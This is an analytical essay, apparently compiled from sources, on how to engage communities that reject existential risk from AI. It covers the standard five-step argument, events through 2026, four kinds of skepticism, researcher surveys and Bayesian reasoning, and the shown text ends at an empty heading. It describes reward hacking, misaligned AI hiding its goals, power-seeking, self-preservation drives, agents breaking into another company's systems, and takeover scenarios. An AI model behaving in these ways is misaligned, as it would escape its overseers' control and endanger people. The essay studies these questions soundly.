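# Bridging the Gap with Communities That Reject Existential Risk from AI

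## The claim of existential risk from AI and the people who reject it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The concerned think this risk is large enough to deserve research and policy now. Skeptics think it is negligible, too speculative to act on, or wrongly prioritized. AI researchers are themselves divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn of losing control over AI, while LeCun thinks the fear is overblown.

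Bridging is the attempt to work across this division through conversation, joint research or joint policy. Anyone who tries it needs to know exactly what the claim is, because two people who reject the claim may be rejecting different parts of it.

### The case for concern

The claim has no canonical text. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that their critics give them no standard argument to answer. Most versions nonetheless pass through five steps:

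1. Someone builds AI far more capable than humans.
2. The goals of this AI differ from what people want.
3. The AI is able to gain power over people, and its goals give it a reason to.
4. People fail to notice or correct this in time.
5. The result is permanent.

The system in step 1 is usually called superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025).

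Step 2 rests on how engineers make modern AI. They train it rather than write its behaviour line by line. As Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an automatic process adjusts trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what its motives are. Training can go wrong when the reward is a poor stand-in for the real aim. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can also go wrong when a goal that worked in training stops working elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and it ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes both cases. Researchers call a system misaligned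 when its goals differ from the intended ones.

The argument for step 3, called instrumental convergence, is that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all pursue them. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips takes resources from everything else and then fights the people who try to stop it. Under step 4, a misaligned system would also have reason to hide its goals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rejects the common misconception that an AI would need to feel anything to do this. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their hold on politics, the economy and culture slowly rather than suddenly.

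Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises about the world by 2070: (1) it becomes feasible to build powerful AI that acts on its own plans; (2) people have strong incentives to build it; (3) aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems seek power over humans; (5) their power-seeking grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplied the estimates to get a probability of about 5% that all six are true. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*.

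Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps above explains much of the disagreement. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, given the steps before it, gets an overall probability of about 33%. Someone who gives each step 50% gets about 3%. A third person may give four steps 80% but the step about power only 1%, and get 0.4%. Comparing two people's overall figures therefore shows very little about which steps they disagree on.

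The philosopher Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish step 3, though he does not conclude that the step is false. He separates three claims that he thinks defenders of the argument run together: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents will seek it, and that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument needs the last claim, and he finds good support only for something much weaker. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other things. He adds that the tomato and key cases involve simple systems, whereas a language model understands moral objections. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right reasons. This refusal shows that a model can state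 the objection in conversation, but it is little evidence of what a more capable agent would do during a long task. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought extreme confidence was hard to justify in either direction.

### From 2014 to the autumn of 2026

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known statement. It called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine, in a passage that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) quotes. Also in 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, publicly warned that people might be unable to control AI at all. The best-remembered rebuttal came from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2015 reputedly compared this fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

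In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a single sentence that hundreds of prominent people signed. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence includes no probability, mechanism or policy, so people with very different views could sign it. Its critics focused on the word "priority".

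Public attention then shifted away from existential risk. Governments at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 focused on other subjects, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) took the lack of discussion as its starting point.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he said both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to pace the development of the most advanced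 systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered that there was "a 0 per cent chance" of the world ending by 2030, according to The Tribune's *TechTonic*. In October, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a conference in India that he put the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at one in three. He cautioned that the figure was intuition and did not come from a model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026).

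### Four kinds of rejection

Some skeptics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think the claim is false. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Pinker's objection that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, when any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Pinker also thinks the paper-clip story confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. Alexander, who puts the risk at about one in five, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the observation that each generation of models has beaten the last at nearly everything. His reply addresses step 1, but Pinker's point about dominance concerns step 3 and needs a separate answer. People who don't believe AI will cause extinction may still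 support safety work. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report of Pinker's views, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously and favours independent oversight.

Others find the danger too distant or speculative to act on. "We are very far away," Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*. If he had to choose, he would worry about an escaped virus. This position can go out of date as the technology changes. In July 2025, Brookings based its case partly on the limits of "today's glitchy AI agents". By the autumn of 2026, Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* described a large and growing share of programmers who mostly supervise agents that write the code. Etzioni may still be right, but people who argue that the danger is distant ought to say what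 developments would show it is close.

A third group thinks that other harms matter more. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two fellow AI researchers made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the extinction statement. They grant that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction and want some research on that risk to continue, but they object to ranking it with nuclear war. Legislatures can pass only so many laws a year and the public can attend to only so many dangers, so they argue that a new top priority would leave less time and attention for surveillance, disinformation or the effects of AI on workers. They also expect warning, because an AI that could do without people would need automated mines, power stations and chip factories, and each of these would give people a chance to reconsider. People concerned about extinction can accept the point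 about attention and still doubt that the warnings would be enough, since, according to step 4, people may miss them or go ahead anyway.

The last kind of rejection targets the people who make the claim. For example, the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the doom story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed. Singal describes a cruder version, the "weirdo argument", which dismisses people worried about AI because many of them come from unusual subcultures in and around Berkeley.

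One person may hold several of these objections at once, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that machines are not trying to take over now or anytime soon, that he has never seen a convincing account of how they would kill everyone, that AI is already doing other harm, and that a decade of doom talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say but distrusts their judgment, so more proof of their sincerity would not reduce his distrust.

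These kinds of rejection are easy to confuse from outside. The philosophical essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* observes that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the danger is negligible or think it should be ignored even though it isn't negligible. Among voters, belief in the danger can be widespread even when AI is a low priority. In polling by David Shor, reproduced in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance.

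### The communities

Machine-learning researchers, who build and study systems that learn from data, disagree about the claim. Those who reject it often fear a different danger. For example, LeCun said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that he most fears centralized control of AI, because people will get all their information through it.

AI ethicists study fairness, accountability and the harms AI does to people, mostly in its present uses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that Timnit Gebru, a prominent member of this community, questioned in June 2023 how much serious attention extinction deserves. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence while concrete technical dangers are not rigorously evaluated.

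Generalist forecasters estimate the probabilities of events in many fields and track their accuracy. Those with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. They tend to start from how often similar events have happened, which gives an unprecedented event a low probability.

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that most attempts to slow it do harm. They can believe this and still expect AI to become powerful. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who once identified with the movement, told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. He puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" because he thinks competition among many actors and the need to pay for every data centre will keep any one system from taking control of the future.

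Religious, labour and political groups approach AI with commitments they already had. A church may ask how AI affects human dignity, or hold that the end of humanity is in God's hands, while a union asks about jobs and wages. Governments weigh national power, as Donald Trump did when he answered the warnings of September 2026 with "Whoever wins AI wins."

### Three aims of bridging

A bridging effort can aim for understanding, changed beliefs or joint action. The two sides understand each other when each can state the other's view in terms the other accepts. Checking whether beliefs have changed requires comparing what people thought before and after the effort. Joint action produces something visible, such as a research project, a standard or a law, and the participants may have different reasons for taking part.

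The right method depends on the aim and on the kind of disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) match methods to kinds of disagreement. Collecting data helps where people differ over facts, translation where they differ over definitions, and critical tests where they differ over what causes what. A difference in values calls for bargaining, or for presenting a proposal in terms of the other side's values. Evidence that might persuade Etzioni, who thinks the danger is far off, could fail to persuade someone whose priority is present injustice.

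Pinker and Alexander had different aims when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined, and they argued in open letters instead. In Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, he repeats his reason for declining, which is that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. Alexander agreed, but wrote that he had wanted to confront Pinker on stage about his public writing on AI, which Alexander considered dishonorable. A debate might have swayed an audience, but it would have been a bad way for either man to learn what the other thought.

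Two rival publications of 2025 led to a more successful exchange, which aimed for less. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and, in one ending, exterminates humanity. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts change over decades and argues that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. The two groups then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) together. They still disagreed fundamentally about the long run, but found that they largely agreed about the next few years and about what policy should put first. The exercise did little to change beliefs, but it gave both sides shared priorities to act on.

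Aims can also conflict. Suppose a union and an AI safety group both want outside auditors inside AI companies, the union to protect jobs and the safety group to prevent loss of control. If the safety group insists that the union agree with it about extinction before they work together, it may lose the union's support and fail to get the auditors. The two groups may get the auditors if they both keep quiet about their reasons, but then disagree about what the auditors should look for.

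## Finding out what a community believes

A union and a safety group can plan around their differences only if each knows what the other thinks. Guesses are unreliable because outsiders mostly hear from the few members of a community who speak in public. Someone who had heard only Hinton would expect AI researchers to fear extinction, and someone who had heard only LeCun would expect them to dismiss the idea. Surveys of thousands of researchers support neither guess. A speaker who guesses wrong may spend an hour telling an audience that AI could become dangerous, when they already agree and want to hear why extinction should take priority over surveillance.

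Asking a community what it believes is harder than it looks, because the same researchers can appear alarmed or unconcerned depending on the question. Each side can therefore find a survey that supports its view.

### What worries AI researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey they ran from University College London. They collected 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024 and identified 165,226 authors. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random. Recipients started 7,595 surveys, which is the 7.6% response rate the team reports, and completed 5,318. The team analysed 4,260. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

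One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. One researcher grouped a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team then revised to 51, putting each answer into up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

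O'Donovan and his co-authors present this figure to counter talk of extinction. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because no worry got more than 11%. Bias got 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, but that doesn't mean 95% of AI researchers dismiss bias.

The figure also depends on how the team categorized the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the four come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though some of those answers have nothing to do with catastrophe. Worries about how people use AI lead whether or not related categories are merged, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says she did most of the sorting. She acknowledges that subjective judgment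 shaped the categories, and that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than named existential risk.

The UCL team also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that they left undefined, is inevitable. About half the respondents agreed. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who did not. Many of these researchers may therefore disagree with step 1 of the argument, before they reach the question of what goals a powerful AI would have.

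### What probability they give

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In its best-known question, it asks them for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The newest results date from December 2024, but the project published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

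Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

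In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also records a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2022 for a similar question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The median doubled in the rise from 5% to 10%, but the mean went up by only about two points. People probably favour round numbers when they answer, so a modest shift in opinion could move the median from one round number to the next.

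The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible. A researcher might see a 60% chance that criminals and governments do serious damage with AI in the next ten years, and a 5% chance that AI ever causes extinction. She would answer 5% if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, but she might well answer misuse if the UCL team asked what worries her most. If all 3,718 people who answered the UCL question shared her views and gave the same answers, their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, and none would name existential risk.

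Researchers in other surveys report several worries at once. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, and for each one, at least a third of participants thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most participants (68%) also thought that AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

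*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which the same 272 experts judged both probability and priority. They rated 24 risks over three rounds and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. A catastrophe meant a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far below extinction. When the experts named their top three concerns, even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. An expert could think a risk quite likely to become catastrophic and still leave it out of the top three.

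The UCL results suggest that AI researchers are not mainly afraid of extinction, and the AI Impacts results suggest that they don't think it impossible either. A visitor who knows both results still doesn't know why the imagined researcher puts misuse first. She may think misuse is more likely, will happen sooner, or is something she can do more to prevent, and each of these reasons calls for a different conversation.

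All of these answers predate the incidents and resignations of 2026. Cybernews polled a very small sample of 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of them found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Most still thought the main dangers came from what people do with AI.

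### How wording changes the answer

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to make sense of, and AI Impacts does not fully understand it. Anyone who asks a community when it expects human-level AI should therefore expect the answer to vary by decades depending on the definition.

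The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers two different futures. A researcher who gives extinction 1% and permanent loss of control 9% will answer 10%. In public debate, people often drop the second half of the phrase. On TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view of the surveyed researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". A skeptical researcher who took the survey could fairly object that this misrepresents her answer.

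People who disagree about extinction can all endorse "safety". *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. The survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone who finds extinction absurd could readily agree. The question is useful for finding support for joint work, but it reveals little about who fears extinction.

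Who answers a survey can affect the results as much as the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard who answered a question adapted from an AI Impacts survey before the event began. Their median estimate fell in the range from 40% to 60%, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The audience had chosen to come to an event about existential risk. The organisers also added a bracketed remark about AI developing "unimpeded", and they offered ranges, whereas AI Impacts let people write any number. More than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys as well. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, so the Harvard figure is weak evidence of how a different audience would answer.

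### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Many people who worry about extinction from AI suspect that skeptics have not heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct attempt to check. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academics and 16.3% worked in industry. Only 9.3%, about ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study.

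Field asked for agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
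| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves (step 3), but they differ a great deal on whether people could simply switch them off (step 4). The exact numbers are unreliable with so few safety researchers, but they suggest that a speaker who wants to discuss the real disagreement with engineers should spend less time on AIs' goals and more on why an off switch might fail.

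Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The figure for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, was 58%. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. People who knew these ideas worried more. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes from such patterns that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

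The data do not establish that unfamiliarity with AI safety causes low concern. Low concern could just as well cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think AI safety is silly have a reason not to read about it. A fellowship in AI safety also selects people who are already concerned and then teaches them the vocabulary. About ten such people in a sample of 111 could produce much of the link by themselves, because the link is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

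People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of Field's respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the name of the theory that predicts this. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. By Field's reasoning, a skeptic could say that people worry about extinction because they know too little about machine learning.

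One part of the study could have shown cause and effect, because Field assigned participants at random to read one of four short texts. One, by Stuart Russell, summarised the worry about misaligned AI, and a *Wired* article that never mentioned extinction served as the comparison. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment would have missed a modest effect. It also tested a few minutes of reading, not months of study. The claim that information would change skeptics' minds therefore remains possible but unproven.

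Treating unfamiliarity as the explanation also risks annoying skeptics who have read the arguments and rejected them, because they will not want a beginner's lesson. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists have often blamed public mistrust on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed.

### Objections to the surveys

Many researchers distrust the AI Impacts surveys, and anyone who quotes the 10% figure to them should know why. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every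 task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

Grace answers that it is important to know whether most researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she adds that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four versions. The median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the others. This is a good answer to the charge that the result depends on a single phrase, but it doesn't resolve Van Erven's complaint, because a person who answers 5% could be thinking of a rogue machine, an engineered plague or a slow loss of political control.

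Low response rates are a problem for all three surveys. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people in 2024 and about a tenth replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. She suspects that the people who reply get less email or strongly want to be heard. She also complains that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, so its results provide little evidence about that community.

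Grace's team invited more people in 2023 and added conferences, partly to meet such criticism. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that survey, reports that most groups the team checked had responded at similar rates. This check cannot show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply, because nobody knows the views of those who didn't. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out how much this could matter. About 40% of respondents had given extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be much lower but still substantial, at about 20%.

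The bias could also be in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. The UCL team likewise expects that people interested in its questions were more likely to answer them.

Critics also object that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace concedes that this criticism is "probably hard to head off", but replies that she has written at length about the counterarguments to extinction from AI and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. Funders may influence which questions a survey includes, but they cannot make a researcher who takes it answer 10% instead of 1%. The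 UCL authors have commitments too. They criticise AI Impacts' survey and urge policymakers to deal with present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Readers who distrust one team because of its outlook should be equally suspicious of the other.

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before they write down a number. He may be right, but a median of 10% still shows what researchers are willing to say about the danger, which is what someone preparing to talk to them needs to know. It would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement of the danger itself.

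### Questions to ask first

Few communities have had surveys this large, and a church, a union branch or a single laboratory probably never will. A dozen private conversations can reveal much of what a survey would, as long as they include some of the quieter members. The first question should come before anyone mentions extinction, because asking about extinction suggests that people ought to worry about it. Skeptics can ask an AI safety group the same questions.

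1. What worries you most about AI, if anything does?
2. How likely do you think it is that AI causes human extinction? How likely is it that people survive but permanently lose control of their future?
3. Do you expect AI that outperforms people at nearly everything? If so, roughly when?
4. Which step in the argument for existential risk do you find least convincing?
5. If you think the risk is real but other problems should come first, is that because they are likelier, nearer, easier to fix or more unjust?
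6. Which arguments on this subject have you already heard, and what was wrong with them?
7. Whose word do you trust about AI, and whose do you discount?
8. What would you like companies or governments to do about AI now, whatever you think about extinction?

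## Disagreement over facts: priors and standards of evidence

Two people can agree about everything AI systems have done so far and still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of two hundred. This is partly because they start from different priors, the probabilities they give a claim before weighing the evidence at hand. People also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some give weight to a careful argument about machines that nobody has built, while others want to see actual events first.

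### Two starting points

Many skeptics start from the view that the world changes slowly and forecasts of doom fail. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has never happened in n opportunities has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening at the next one, so the chance of extinction from any cause is about 1 in 3,000 per century. People who predict catastrophe also have a poor record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not occur.

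Someone can hold this prior without thinking that AI is weak. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he puts the risk of extinction from AI in the same category as the chance that "aliens might land tomorrow". He blames science fiction for the fear.

Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence against existential risk from AI than it looks. No machine was smarter than people during those 300,000 years, so the record is a poor guide to what such a machine would do. Nobody could have observed a different record either, because no one would be left after an extinction. Some forecasts of disaster also turn out wrong because people act on them. For example, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons after chemists warned that they were destroying the ozone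 layer. And change can be fast. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938.

People worried about AI risk often start from a different pattern, that more intelligent species have often displaced less intelligent ones. As humans spread across Australia and the Americas, most of the large animals there died out. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. Humans did not have to hate gorillas for this to happen. Someone who starts from this pattern will want to know why humans would fare better than gorillas after building something smarter than themselves.

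Nearly all these cases involve one species, *Homo sapiens*, so they are closer to one observation than to dozens. Scientists still dispute how many of the large animals died from hunting and how many from a changing climate. Human power also owes a lot to numbers, language and inherited tools, and one very intelligent person without them would not displace many gorillas. Rats and bacteria do very well alongside people without being intelligent. The biggest difference is that people design AI systems, test them and control their power supply, while gorillas had no such control over humans.

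In *2023*, an essay about why he is not a "doomer", Dean Ball recalls asking himself whether AI was "a new thing under the sun" or fitted the pattern of earlier technologies. A person can give some probability to each answer. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that AI is like earlier technologies, and puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% if so. She allows a 10% chance that AI is more like a new species, and puts the chance of extinction at 20% in that case. Her overall figure is 0.09% plus 2%, or about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility she thinks unlikely. Asking her how sure she is about the 90% would be more useful than arguing with her about the gorilla analogy.

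### Why shared evidence can widen the gap

Bayes' rule gives the probability a person should hold after seeing new evidence. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

In this hypothetical example, a skeptic starts with a 0.1% probability that the risk is real, and a concerned person starts with 20%. They then see evidence that both agree is ten times more likely if the risk is real than if it is not. Later they see two more independent pieces of equally strong evidence.

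| | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.1% (1 to 999) | 20% (1 to 4) | 20 |
| After one piece | 1% (10 to 999) | 71% (10 to 4) | 70 |
| After two pieces | 9% (100 to 999) | 96% (100 to 4) | 87 |
| After three pieces | 50% (1,000 to 999) | 99.6% (1,000 to 4) | 50 |

Both people reason correctly and multiply their odds by ten with each piece of evidence, but the first piece widens the gap between them from 20 points to 70. The gap starts to close only after the third. After the first piece, the concerned person may feel ignored, because the skeptic's estimate has risen by less than one point, even though it is now about ten times what it was.

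In practice, people rarely agree on the likelihood ratio. A skeptic may say that badly supervised AI agents would break into computers whether or not AI could ever cause extinction, and so treat a break-in as only 1.5 times likelier if the risk is real. That would raise her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 0.15%. The same ratio would raise even the concerned person's estimate only from 20% to 27%. Several incidents with the same cause are also much weaker evidence than several independent ones. So it is unsurprising that forecasters with opposed views hardly changed each other's minds in one organised project, despite weeks of argument.

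The example suggests two questions to ask about any piece of news. How likely did the person think the risk was beforehand, and how surprising would the news be if the risk were not real? People who argue about the news without asking either can easily mistake a difference in priors for stubbornness.

### Long chains of argument

Skeptics often distrust the argument for existential risk because it has so many steps. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that the argument's defenders build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The argument has five steps, and multiplying their probabilities supports part of this complaint. If an argument had ten steps, each 90% likely, every step would be persuasive but the conclusion would have only a 35% chance of being right.

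But the method can also produce numbers that are much too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%. Estimates of the risk from AI could be too low for the same reason. Someone who learned that companies had built a superintelligence without noticing that its goals were wrong would have reason to think it more likely that they would also fail to notice it gaining power.

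People concerned about AI risk also reply that disaster could come by many routes. An AI might seize control by itself, help a small group seize it, design a plague for a terrorist, or slowly push people out of decisions. Five independent routes with a 4% chance each give an overall chance of 18.5%. Similarly, a 1% chance of catastrophe each year gives about a 40% chance over fifty years.

These calculations wrongly assume that the routes are independent. If every route requires AI far more capable than people, a skeptic who gives that only a 10% chance should never put the total risk above 10%, however many routes are listed. Adding routes persuades only someone who already accepts the assumption they share. It is better to identify that assumption and discuss it.

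Even sympathetic readers can find steps missing from the argument for existential risk. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but criticizes their book for leaving its other premises implicit and doing too little to defend them. The reviewer cannot say that these premises are fatally flawed. Someone preparing to talk to skeptics could therefore write out every step of the argument, including the ones that seem obvious.

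### Argument without observation

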